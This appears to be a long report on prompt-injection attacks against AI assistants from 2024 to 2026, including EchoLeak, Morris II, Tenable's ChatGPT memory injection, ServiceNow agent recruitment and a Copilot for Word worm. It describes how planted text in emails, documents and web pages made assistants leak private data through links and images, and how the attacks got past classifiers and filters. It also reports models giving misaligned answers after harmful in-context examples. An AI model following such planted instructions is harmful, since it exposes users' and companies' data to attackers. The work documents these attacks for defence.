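*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar pattern in small models that call tools. After a call fails, the model often repeats it, even though the error message is in its context. Deleting the failed call does not help a model that always picks the most likely token, because this restores the exact context that led to the mistake. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

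Cleaning up the history can also do damage. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the earlier evidence for self-conditioning came from edited histories with no outside environment. An office assistant's mistakes can have consequences outside the conversation. If Dana's assistant has booked the loading bay for the wrong day, deleting that step from its history leaves the booking in place and the assistant with no record of it.

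### From a mistake to a threat

These experiments support the middle part of the hypothesis, that one mistake makes another more likely. They do not show why Copilot became hostile, because a model that makes addition errors is still doing the task it was given.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, come closest to testing that last step. They took eight harmful answers with reckless advice about either money or extreme sports and put them in a model's context in different ways. They then asked the model 64 questions, most of them on other subjects, and counted how many answers were badly misaligned. A second model scored the answers, and people who did not know the conditions checked a sample.

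Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the answers in its context appeared as examples of how the assistant responds than when the same words appeared as documents to consult. For a person who felt isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off existing friends and family when given the examples, but learning the language and finding a community when given the documents.

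The researchers also placed the harmful answers in genuine conversation histories, under the assistant's role tag. The rate of misaligned answers was between 0% and 4.8% in both Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1 when the final message was neutral. When the final message told the model to continue in the same style, the rate rose by about 45 points in Gemini. In Grok it reached 35.2% after the financial advice and 19.0% after the sports advice. The same instruction produced no misaligned answers when the earlier advice was safe. In a smaller screening of other models, the researchers found no gap between examples and documents in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

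These results count against the simple hypothesis that any model that sees it has done harm will go on doing harm, but a narrower version could still be true. Copilot made its mistakes partway through a reply, with no new user message to interrupt it, and a half-finished reply encourages a model to continue in the same manner. Copilot in 2024 also used a much older model. However, Liu and colleagues used advice that was actually dangerous, and nobody has yet shown experimentally that a model can turn hostile because of a harmless habit that a user has merely called harmful. An attacker can also give a model a misleading past by forging text that resembles its reasoning, an attack researchers measured in 2026.

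### When harmless output disappears

Microsoft responded to the emoji incident by strengthening its filters. Stricter filters can also block more harmless text, causing the assistant to refuse or withhold ordinary answers. Users had seen something similar without any attack. 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes Copilot writing out the meaning of a mild slang word and then deleting it. A filter that checked the answer only after it began to appear on screen would explain this.

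An attacker can cause such false alarms on purpose to stop people from using a service, which security engineers call a denial-of-service attack. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) studies an attacker who adds a short text to the template that a victim's software wraps around every request. The attacker might do this by exploiting a flaw in the software or persuading the victim to install a tampered template. The user sees only that ordinary requests keep failing.

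The main target was Llama Guard, Meta's open model for classifying conversations as safe or unsafe. With access to the filter's parameters, the researchers found additions of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of safe requests. Without that access, the attack blocked between 51% and 87%, depending on where they placed the text. They also tested whether the attack could make GPT-4o itself refuse safe requests, and it rejected fewer than 16%. Llama Guard 3 was easier to attack than the first version, which suggests that its developers concentrated on catching harmful requests and focused less on avoiding false alarms.

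Two existing defences reduced the attack's success but made the filter nearly useless, because it then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and flagged more than 10% of ordinary ones. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers separately tested how often filters designed to detect injections make mistakes.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao needed a way into the victim's own software, but the attacker in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) only had to put a document where the assistant would retrieve it. A single "blocker" document made a retrieval system refuse to answer a chosen question, and the attack worked with several language models. Existing safety measures did not detect the weakness. Most of them reward a model for refusing bad requests, so an assistant that refuses too readily may even score well.

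Such a document could make Dana's assistant refuse every question about the chair delivery while answering everything else normally, so she would have no obvious reason to suspect an attack. In 2024, the researchers' automated technique produced documents that were easy to detect. They left open whether an attacker could make inconspicuous ones without explicit instructions, or a single document that blocked a whole class of questions.

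Neither study tested whether a user's claim about emojis, or about dates written in figures, could lead a separate output filter to withhold a harmless answer. Zhang, Xiong and Mao attacked the check on incoming requests, and the blocker documents influenced whether the model answered.

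## 2024 to 2025: From a planted email to leaked company data

The emoji request made Copilot give users unpleasant answers, but the harm was limited to the conversation, and they could close the window. In the same weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger was showing Microsoft that an answer from Microsoft 365 Copilot could send an employee's private email to a stranger. Even a harmless-looking answer could do this if it contained a web address with the private data written into it.

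### A login code hidden in a link

Rehberger describes the attack in *Microsoft Copilot* (2024), a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The attacker sends the victim an email or shares a document that contains planted instructions. When the victim asks Copilot about the email or document, the instructions make it search the mailbox for other information, such as sales figures or a login code for the workplace chat service Slack. Copilot then writes what it finds into the address of a link, using characters that are invisible on screen. The victim sees an ordinary link, and clicking it sends the data to the attacker's server.

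Rehberger expected the injection to work, since nobody had a solution to prompt injection, but he was surprised that Copilot ran the search without asking the user. The attacker could therefore bring material unrelated to the victim's question into the context, as long as the victim had permission to open it.

Rehberger first reported only the invisible characters, on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. The rating was reasonable for the characters alone, which do little harm without an injection to exploit them. He replied that the rating would be too low if an attacker combined them with other flaws, but got no answer. On 10 February he sent a full demonstration that leaked sales data, and Microsoft opened a case three days later. In April Microsoft asked for time until the end of May, and in mid-May it was still working on a comprehensive fix.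 By early July his demonstrations had stopped working. He published the details on 24 August, after Microsoft had read a draft and raised no concerns.

He had recommended that Copilot stop displaying hidden characters, stop calling tools automatically and ideally stop displaying clickable links. Links seemed to disappear from the answers, but prompt injection still worked. He asked Microsoft what it had changed so that other companies could learn from it, but Microsoft never told him.

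### How an address carries data

An image in an answer can leak data without the click that a link requires. The attacker doesn't need a real picture or page at the address, because a server's owner can record every request, even those for pages that don't exist.

Rehberger had reported the image version in Bing Chat in 2023. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026), he credits Microsoft as the first company to acknowledge and fix the problem. The makers of Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT followed. Because of Microsoft's fix, his 2024 attack had to use a link that the victim needed to click.

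Tools give an attacker more ways to extract data. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that can write to a public code library and could be made to publish private data there. A tool can leak information even when it sends no private text, because an attacker who can observe whether the assistant used it learns one bit. Willison, in *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, describes a similar demonstration from August 2024. A user asked Copilot to summarise an email, and hidden text in the email told Copilot to look up a yes-or-no fact about company earnings in internal files, then run one of two web searches depending on the answer. Ten such answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. This is too slow to be a practical way to copy a document, but it could be enough to narrow down an unpublished earnings figure.

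### EchoLeak

The best-known case came from Aim Labs, the research team at the security startup Aim Security. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, the team spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot functioned. In January 2025 it reported an attack it named EchoLeak, now catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. EchoLeak was zero-click, meaning the victim did not need to open, click or approve anything the attacker planted.

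There are two detailed accounts of the EchoLeak vulnerability. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) was written for the team that found it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, is based entirely on the public record and did not involve reproducing the attack.

In both descriptions, the attacker is an outsider who has no account at the company, cannot put questions to its Copilot, and can only send an email. The email carries no attachment or malicious program, so ordinary email security is unlikely to stop it.

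Suppose Dana receives such an email and never opens it. A week later she asks Copilot how much parental leave she can take. The email covers several subjects that employees often ask about, including leave, so Copilot's search retrieves it along with the company's policy. The context now contains her question, the policy, the conversation so far and the attacker's instructions. The model follows those instructions, picking out the most sensitive item in the context and writing it into the address of an image in its answer. When Dana's browser displays the answer, it requests the image, which sends the data to the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image or link.

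The attack worked only if Dana asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, which the term "zero-click" can obscure. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he gives no success rate.

The accounts also differ on how much could leak. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot access internal files. Ravia, whose account is first-hand, limits the leak to data in the model's context, which includes the chat history, whatever Copilot has retrieved from Microsoft Graph and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. By his account, the attacker could not request a particular file and got only the most sensitive item already in the context. The context might contain nothing worth stealing after a question about leave, but it would contain much more if a manager had spent the morning discussing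 redundancies with Copilot. Rehberger's attack was more flexible because the injection ran its own search, but it needed a click.

### The safeguards that failed

Microsoft had anticipated much of this attack and had protected Copilot at several points between the email and the attacker's server. EchoLeak bypassed all the protections listed in the table.

| Safeguard | Where it acted | What it was meant to stop |
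|---|---|---|
| XPIA classifier, a filter for indirect injection | Before the model read the email | Planted instructions reaching the model |
| Removal of external links | On the finished answer | The user following a link to a stranger's server |
| Removal of external images | On the finished answer | The browser contacting a stranger's server automatically |
| Content security policy, a list of servers from which the page may load images | In the browser | Requests to any server not on the list |
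| References to sources | In the answer the user sees | The user relying on an answer without knowing which documents shaped it |

The researchers got past these defenses in stages. Their first working version needed the user to click a link. A later one loaded an image automatically but worked only if the user had already accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar website. The final version required neither the click nor the invitation.

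That history shows why several imperfect safeguards can give less protection than they appear to. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier, the image filter and the browser's list each stop nine out of ten attempts. If their failures were independent, only one attempt in 1,000 would get through all three. But instead of sending attempts at random, Aim Labs studied each safeguard until it found a weakness, then combined ways around all three in one email. An equally patient criminal could have done the same.

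Human approval did not help either, because Copilot needed it to send an email but not to display an answer. Displaying an answer that contained an external image also sent data out, even though displaying an answer seems to affect only the employee's screen.

Aim Security gave two different answers about whether companies could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. *EchoLeak*, Aim's question-and-answer page, says that Copilot's default configuration was at fault and that organisations could have set Copilot to ignore external email. That setting should have worked, because it would have kept the planted text out of the context. But it would also have prevented Dana from using Copilot to ask about her supplier's delivery, and few companies would give that up to guard against an attack nobody had yet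 described.

### Repair and severity

Microsoft took about five months to deal with the report. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that this was unusually long, partly because the problem was new and Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited for the repair before publishing on 11 June, the day Microsoft released its advisory.

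Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) also shows a lower score of 7.5 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two agreed on how easy the flaw was to exploit, a component worth 3.9 points. They disagreed about its impact, which Microsoft put at 4.7 points and NIST at 3.6. NIST counted only the loss of confidential data. Microsoft added a small loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter something, and judged that the damage extended beyond the component with the flaw. The scoring formula multiplies the total by 1.08 in such cases:

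1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Neither score measures how likely an attack was. They describe how bad a successful one would be and how little stands in its way.

Nobody has reported a criminal using EchoLeak. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation in its assessment of 14 June 2025, and Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. Microsoft runs the service, so it was best placed to look for signs of the attack, but Goldman's article does not explain how Microsoft checked. A victim would have had trouble noticing the attack because the assistant's answer did not list the email as a source.

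Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and no attacker is known to have used it. Rehberger had also leaked sales data from the same product a year earlier. Both facts qualify Reddy and Gujral's claims that EchoLeak is the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, and that such attacks had been considered largely theoretical. Aim makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, calling EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a widely used AI product that neither depended on specific user behaviour nor restricted what data could leak. Rehberger's 2024 attack needed a click, and the demonstration with two web searches could reveal only the answer to a prepared question.

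### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia argues that EchoLeak belongs to a new class of attack, which he calls an LLM (large language model) scope violation. He defines this as an attacker's instructions, sent through untrusted input, making the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He argues that an email from outside the company should not be able to draw on data from inside it, based on the principle of least privilege, an old computer security rule that gives every program only the access it needs.

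Ravia justifies the new name by comparing prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there. Distinguishing one kind, the stack overflow, helped security engineers develop a specific defence called the stack canary, a value placed in memory that the program checks for tampering. Ravia hopes that a more precise name for one kind of prompt injection will lead to similarly specific defences. Aim also had a commercial reason to want the category, since it was offering a product to protect against such attacks.

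Willison (2025) disagrees in a post with the same title as Ravia's. He had seen the same kind of leak in a dozen products and did not think it needed its own term. In his view, the basic fault has always been that a model cannot take account of where its tokens came from once they are joined together.

The earlier cases mostly support Willison. Rehberger's 2024 attack fits Ravia's definition exactly, because an outsider's email made Copilot read private messages that the user had not asked about. The 2023 test, in which a web page led Bing Chat to coax out a user's name and put it in a link, does too. Ravia compares the model to a program that uses its high privileges on behalf of a less privileged one, which is the confused deputy that David C describes. The official records also used existing categories. Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025),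 the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it under command injection, and GCVE's current entry uses the broader heading of injection.

A name for a known class can still be useful if it helps people build a defence. This one covers a narrower group than prompt injection. The users who made a jobs bot insult a senator in 2022 were injecting prompts, but no private data was involved. The words "without the user's explicit consent" are hard to apply, though. Suppose Dana asks whether the supplier's new delivery date clashes with anything in her calendar. To answer, the assistant has to connect an outsider's email with internal data. She wants it to do that, but she hasn't consented to the use of each calendar entry. A stack canary works because the program can compare two exact values, whereas the assistant has no such value to check and must judge what Dana meant.

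Reddy and Gujral propose a cruder rule that software could enforce. Copilot would answer from internal sources unless the user asked it to include external ones. In the parental leave example, the rule would have kept the planted email out of the context. It would not help if Dana asked about a malicious email directly, as the victims in Rehberger's demonstrations did.

### A diagram replaces the link

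In August 2025, two months after the EchoLeak advisory, the researcher Adam Logue reported another way to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, the user asked Copilot to summarise a spreadsheet that contained hidden instructions. Following those instructions, Copilot instead searched for recent company emails and drew a diagram that looked like a login button, with the emails' contents in its link. A user who believed the document required a login would click the button and send the emails to the attacker.

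The attack had almost the same structure as Rehberger's the year before, with planted text, an automatic search and an address that carried the data. The new element was the diagram. Copilot could turn a text description into a chart with Mermaid, a common tool whose charts can contain links. A similar flaw in Cursor, a code editor, had been worse because its diagrams could load outside images without a click.

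Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack at first. It confirmed the flaw on 8 September, after Logue sent video evidence. By 26 September, it had fixed the flaw by removing clickable links from the diagrams. Logue received no reward because the company's bounty programme did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The repair was quick and apparently complete, but it applied to only one feature. In July 2025 Microsoft had written that it looks for variants of a reported flaw as well as fixing it, and that after Rehberger's report on images it had also blocked certain untrusted links. That search evidently missed the links in diagrams. Each new way of presenting an answer, whether as a chart, a formatted page or a generated file, can contain addresses that existing filters don't examine. Within weeks of the diagram repair, Rehberger reported a leak through a new feature that displayed web pages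 inside Copilot's answers. In December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak published three more zero-click leaks under the name ReLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

### An innocent request and an untrusted answer

EchoLeak showed that an answer can be unsafe to display even when the user's request is harmless. Dana's question was harmless and she had every right to the documents behind the answer, but a stranger had determined part of what Copilot wrote. Before these cases, it was natural to judge the danger of an exchange by what the user asked for, and so to watch someone who requested malware but not someone who asked about parental leave.

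Reddy and Gujral therefore tell developers to "treat model outputs as untrusted until vetted by a policy gate", by which they mean ordinary software that checks an answer before anyone sees it, before another system stores it and before it causes a request to an outside server. Websites have long treated text typed by visitors as untrusted. Applying the same suspicion to a company's own assistant is less familiar, but it is needed because the assistant's output may include whatever a stranger put into the context.

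Microsoft had reached a similar position by July 2025. It still used classifiers and marked untrusted text to help the model recognise it, but wrote that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". It aimed to design its products so that a successful injection would do no harm, and compared this with the protections that stop attackers from exploiting memory errors in ordinary software.

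This put in general terms what Microsoft had already been doing piece by piece. It had blocked images in Bing Chat in 2023, and Copilot was already removing external links and images from its answers when Aim Labs began its work. Those filters treated the answer as untrusted, but they caught only the forms of links and images that their designers had thought of.

Willison calls the underlying danger the "lethal trifecta", a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Rehberger observes that Microsoft 365 Copilot has the first two by default, since an office assistant would be of little use if it could read neither the company's files nor its incoming mail. He thinks a company can realistically control only the way data gets out, which explains why most repairs have focused on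 that.

Reddy and Gujral reach much the same conclusion when they assess eight possible defences against each stage of an attack like EchoLeak. They expect four to stop the final automatic leak:

- restricting which web addresses an answer may contain
- a strict list of servers that the browser may contact
- a controlled intermediary that fetches all images
- approval by a person before Copilot uses external content.

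They expect neither separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt nor using only internal sources by default to be enough by itself. These are judgements, since they ran no experiments. Their rating for internal sources seems harsh, because they write elsewhere that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects.

Restricting how data leaves the company protects that data but does not make the assistant's answers more accurate. In his 2024 post, Rehberger also showed a Word document that made Copilot act as a scammer posing as a parody of Microsoft's security software. This attack did not need to send data out of the company, so a filter that looks only for outgoing addresses would have found nothing to remove.

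## 2024 to 2026: Answers that carry the attacker's instruction onward

A filter that searches answers for outgoing addresses will let through an answer that repeats the attacker's instruction in plain words. The repetition does no harm while only a person reads it, but it becomes dangerous when an assistant later reads the answer, whether in the next turn, in a colleague's mailbox or in a saved file. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues' test application saved a copied instruction of this kind in its notes. From 2024 onward, researchers showed that such copies could also travel between people, models and documents.

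### Morris II, a worm made of email text

A computer worm is a harmful program that copies itself from one machine to the next. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) described a worm made of ordinary text that spreads between email assistants. They named it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

The planted text has three parts. One gets the model to obey the rest, another tells it to repeat the planted text in its answer, and the last tells it to do something harmful, such as listing phone numbers from other emails. In simplified form:

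G(before + x + after) → harmful content + x

Here G is the model, x is the planted text, and "before" and "after" are any harmless text around it. Unlike an ordinary prompt, x makes the model repeat x in its answer, so the next model to read that answer receives the same instruction.

Suppose the attacker emails Dana, and her assistant stores the message with her other mail for later searches. A week later, her colleague Tom writes to her, and she has the assistant draft a reply. The search retrieves the attacker's email as background. The model answers Tom's question, but it also adds private details from Dana's other emails and repeats the attacker's text. When Dana sends the reply, Tom's assistant stores it, and his mailbox can now pass the text on in the same way without any further action by the attacker.

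Cohen and colleagues call the worm zero-click, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the application still has to store, retrieve and process the hostile text automatically.

The researchers built their own email assistant, ran it on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, and filled it with 50 real emails from one researcher's account. They counted the attack as having spread only if the search retrieved the planted email, the model reproduced the planted text word for word, and the reply contained at least one private detail from the other emails. Requiring an exact copy makes the results conservative, since a slightly altered copy might also work.

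The outcome depended on how many emails the assistant read before writing each reply. The table gives the results for Gemini Pro.

| Emails in the context | Chance that the search retrieved the planted email | Chance that the model copied it and added private details | Emails received per spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10 to 20 |
| 20 to 30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2 to 5 |
| 35 to 50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About 10 |

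When the assistant read only a few emails, the planted one was seldom among them, but the model copied it perfectly whenever it was. The planted email was nearly always included when the assistant read most of the mailbox, but the model then often failed to copy it. The worm spread fastest at context sizes between these two. GPT-4 also copied perfectly with small contexts and less reliably with larger ones. The percentages are rough because each context size was tested with only 25 incoming emails, all from the same mailbox.

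This worm stays in the mailbox until a new message causes the assistant to retrieve it. Cohen and colleagues also built one that spreads as soon as it arrives. They hid the instruction in an image attached to an email sent to a test application that used the model's output to choose what to do with each message. The image made the model produce output that caused the application to forward the email to others.

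### A larger test, and what it leaves out

In a later version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues used 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. They added the worm to each mailbox and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 drafts, divided equally among replies, expansions of emails the employee had begun, and new emails written from a subject line.

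With 20 emails in the context, about one in five replies and expanded emails carried the worm and some private data. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line because the subjects had less in common with the planted email, so the search retrieved it less often.

The harmless text at the start of the planted email strongly affected whether the search retrieved it. When the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it included the planted email 77.1% of the time if the email opened with a paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% of the time if it opened with general greetings. An attacker who knows where the victim works can therefore make retrieval more likely by opening with text about the company.

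The one-in-five figure probably overstates the risk in a real mailbox. Each test mailbox held 101 emails, so a context of 20 contained about a fifth of the mailbox. In a mailbox with ten years of correspondence, the planted email would be one of thousands that could fill those 20 places. An attacker could compensate by sending several emails on different subjects, but the researchers did not measure this.

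The researchers tested whether the text survives repeated copying by simulating chains of 20 employees, in which each model read the previous model's email. They always placed that email in the context so that a failed search could not end the chain. The rate of successful copying stayed above 90% until the 11th step, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th, depending on the size of the context. With 10 emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the text almost every time through all 20 steps, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%.

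Morris II is a poor tool for stealing data. The planted text changes what an email contains, but the application determines where the email goes, so the private details reach colleagues and customers instead of the attacker. Some of the details are also false. In a test limited to email addresses, 26% of the addresses in the output were missing from the source emails when the context held 10 emails, and 37% were missing when it held 100. The researchers describe the attacker's aim as spam or embarrassment. A person who reads the draft before sending it would also have a good chance of noticing a list of other people's phone numbers at the bottom, even if the attacker hid the instruction.

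Because the worm has to copy itself, it leaves the same passage in the model's input and output. Cohen and colleagues used this to build a detector that compares each draft with the emails the model used to write it. In their main test, it caught every copy and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless drafts. It was less accurate on a separate collection of Hillary Clinton's emails. They did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works, who might have the model reword the instruction at each step.

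The later conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each email client compromised 20 others within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one email in five, a client would have to send about 100 drafts to different people to reach 20, so the result depends on either a busy mailbox or more reliable copying.

The researchers ran all of these tests in a laboratory, on an application they had written, to avoid releasing a worm. They named Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Google Workspace as products with the features the worm needs, but did not test it on either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* fairly describes the result as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not that one has been observed on public email systems.

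### Conversation injection in ChatGPT

Morris II needs a second person's assistant to read the copied text, but the security company Tenable found that ChatGPT's answers could carry an attacker's instruction onward within a single conversation. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) describes seven vulnerabilities and techniques, most of which the company tested on ChatGPT with GPT-4o.

When a user asked ChatGPT to open a web page, ChatGPT passed the job to a separate model called SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's saved memories or the rest of the conversation. Tenable checked this by saving a memory that asked for emojis in every response. ChatGPT's own responses included emojis, but SearchGPT's did not. Tenable found SearchGPT very easy to manipulate with planted text, but SearchGPT had no private data to leak.

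The researchers therefore had SearchGPT write an instruction for ChatGPT. They planted text in the comments under a blog post and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. The table shows the attack over two turns.

| Turn | Model | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SearchGPT | The blog post and the planted comment, but no private data | A summary that ends with an instruction for ChatGPT |
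| First | ChatGPT | The user's request and SearchGPT's summary | An answer that includes the summary and the instruction |
| Second | ChatGPT | The user's next message, the saved memories and the whole conversation, including its own earlier answer | An answer that follows the instruction and leaks private data |

Tenable calls this conversation injection. A fault in how the website displayed code blocks hid the added instruction in the first answer from the user, but ChatGPT still read it. The researchers had found a way around OpenAI's link check, so in the second turn the data left through image URLs, as in EchoLeak.

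The isolation failed because it worked in only one direction. It kept private data from reaching the model that read the web, but it let that model's output into the context of the model that held the private data. The output became part of ChatGPT's side of the conversation, and ChatGPT treated it as its own. Tenable summarized this by saying that ChatGPT "is prompt-injecting itself". In 2026, researchers measured how readily models trust text that resembles their own output.

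ChatGPT sometimes rewrote SearchGPT's summary to suit the user's question, which might remove the attacker's instruction by accident. A system could also remove instructions on purpose, for example by accepting only a few fixed kinds of information from the browsing model. But a summary requires free text, which can contain an instruction.

In another test, the researchers set up a website with humorous information about their own team, under the name "LLM Ninjas". They asked ChatGPT about the team without naming a page, and it searched the web, found their site and followed the planted text. They chose an obscure subject so that few other sites would compete with theirs. An attacker would find it harder to get the same result for a popular question.

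Conversation injection lasts only as long as the conversation, so Tenable used SearchGPT's answer to make ChatGPT save a memory with an instruction to leak private information in every future response. According to Tenable, ChatGPT adds its memories to the system prompt. A sentence from a stranger's comment could therefore end up beside OpenAI's instructions, at the top of the instruction hierarchy.

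### What OpenAI had repaired

On 30 December 2024, Tenable sent OpenAI a full report of the memory attack. The timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists six requests for a status update between January and March 2025 and no replies. The advisory still lists no solution, and neither does a related Tenable advisory about the check on links.

Those entries may be out of date, because Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* records two repairs. OpenAI improved the check on links and restricted a feature that let a web link open ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in and send it automatically. Before that, anyone who could get a user to click such a link could write the user's prompt.

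In November 2025 Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the vulnerabilities and that several of its demonstrations still succeeded on the newer GPT-5. The two recorded repairs make it harder to get planted text into ChatGPT and private data out, but neither stops ChatGPT from reading another model's words as part of its own conversation. Tenable doubted that anyone would fix prompt injection systematically in the near future, and it advised AI companies to make sure safeguards such as the link check work properly.

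### Agents that recruit other agents

An agent can also pass an attacker's instruction directly to another agent. Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist platform lets them run several AI agents that can find one another and share work. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that an attacker could exploit this cooperation between agents, even with Now Assist's protection features switched on. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker could copy and send out company data, change records and gain higher privileges.

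AppOmni calls the attack second-order prompt injection. Suppose an outsider plants an instruction in a support ticket, and an agent that only sorts tickets reads it. The sorting agent cannot open personnel files, but it can ask for help from another agent that can. The second agent then receives the request from an agent on its own team. A filter on incoming tickets does not check this request, and limiting what the sorting agent can open does not prevent it.

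AppOmni and ServiceNow agree on how the software behaves but not on whether it is a fault. Aaron Costello, who leads AppOmni's research in this area, called the discovery alarming because the behavior is the expected result of the default settings and "isn't a bug in the AI". According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended. The company explained the risks more clearly in its documentation but did not change the product.

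ServiceNow has a point, since agents that could not call on one another would be less useful, and customers can change the settings. But AppOmni found that the software put agents into shared teams by default, so a company that never checked that setting would not know its agents were grouped together. AppOmni advises customers to have a person supervise agents, turn off the option that lets agents act without supervision, keep agents with different duties apart, and use monitoring, which AppOmni sells.

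Researchers have since built other self-spreading attacks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveyed 36 prompt-injection incidents, including demonstrations, and counted how many stages of a full attack each one completed, from first entry to final damage. Three were AI worms, which completed more stages than any other category, and two of those completed five. One worm, AgentHopper, spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied spread between different agent platforms, again in controlled research environments.

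### Companies that write to other people's memories

Evidence of copied instructions outside the laboratory came from marketing in February 2026. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies had added a hidden instruction to that request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it before others. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning, a form of memory poisoning.

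If Dana clicks such a button on a furniture maker's website, she gets the summary she wanted. Her assistant may also save a note that the company is a reliable supplier. Months later, she asks the assistant which firms to approach for new desks, and the note enters the context along with her question.

Dana's click submits the planted words as part of Dana's own request, so they would normally carry the user tag and its higher privilege. A check that compares a new memory with what the user asked for could also be misled, because the planted words appear to be Dana's. The attacker is still the company that wrote the button. Tenable had reported the same vulnerability to OpenAI in April 2025, when it found that ChatGPT automatically sent requests that arrived through a link.

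Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries and noted that free tools for making them were available. The count covers 60 days, according to Computing's *'Summarise with AI' can secretly sway recommendations, researchers warn*.

These are counts of attempts. They show that ordinary businesses were trying to alter the memories of other people's assistants, which no laboratory study could show. They do not measure how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. The real number of companies may be higher, because the total includes only what Microsoft's researchers came across.

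A biased recommendation does less damage than a stolen mailbox, but the user is less likely to notice it. The assistant would probably have named some supplier anyway, so Dana has no reason to ask why it named this one. Microsoft's researchers were most worried about advice on health, finance and security, where a wrong recommendation could do serious harm.

### Copilot for Word and the document that infects the next one

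On 28 July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published a similar finding about Microsoft's Copilot for Word, which can draft or edit a document using other documents as sources. Måløy hid instructions in a source document, and Copilot both followed them and copied them into the new document.

A person reading the source document in Word would not notice the instructions, which were in small white text on a white page. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document to the model, so the model receives the hidden text as ordinary text. One instruction altered figures in the new document. The other was for Copilot to copy the whole planted text into that document. Måløy described the mechanism but withheld the exact wording of the instructions.

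Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, gives the example of a market analysis downloaded from the internet that contains hidden text. When an employee uses it as a source for a financial report, Copilot changes figures in the report and copies the hidden text into it. If a colleague uses the report as a template for another document, the process repeats, although the colleague has never seen the market analysis. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* confirms that in Måløy's test the process continued after the original file was gone.

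This makes the attack hard to trace. The second report comes from inside the company and has a known author, so an employee has good reason to trust it. A rule that keeps external documents away from Copilot would block the market analysis but not the infected report. Tracking the source of each passage could catch the copied text, but Word would have to preserve that information each time Copilot produced a new file.

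Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and they agreed to wait 144 days before publication instead of the usual 90. In early April Microsoft released a new version of the editing feature. Måløy confirmed that his original wording no longer worked, but he then got the attack working again with different wording. At the end of the 144 days, he reported that he could still reproduce this kind of attack.

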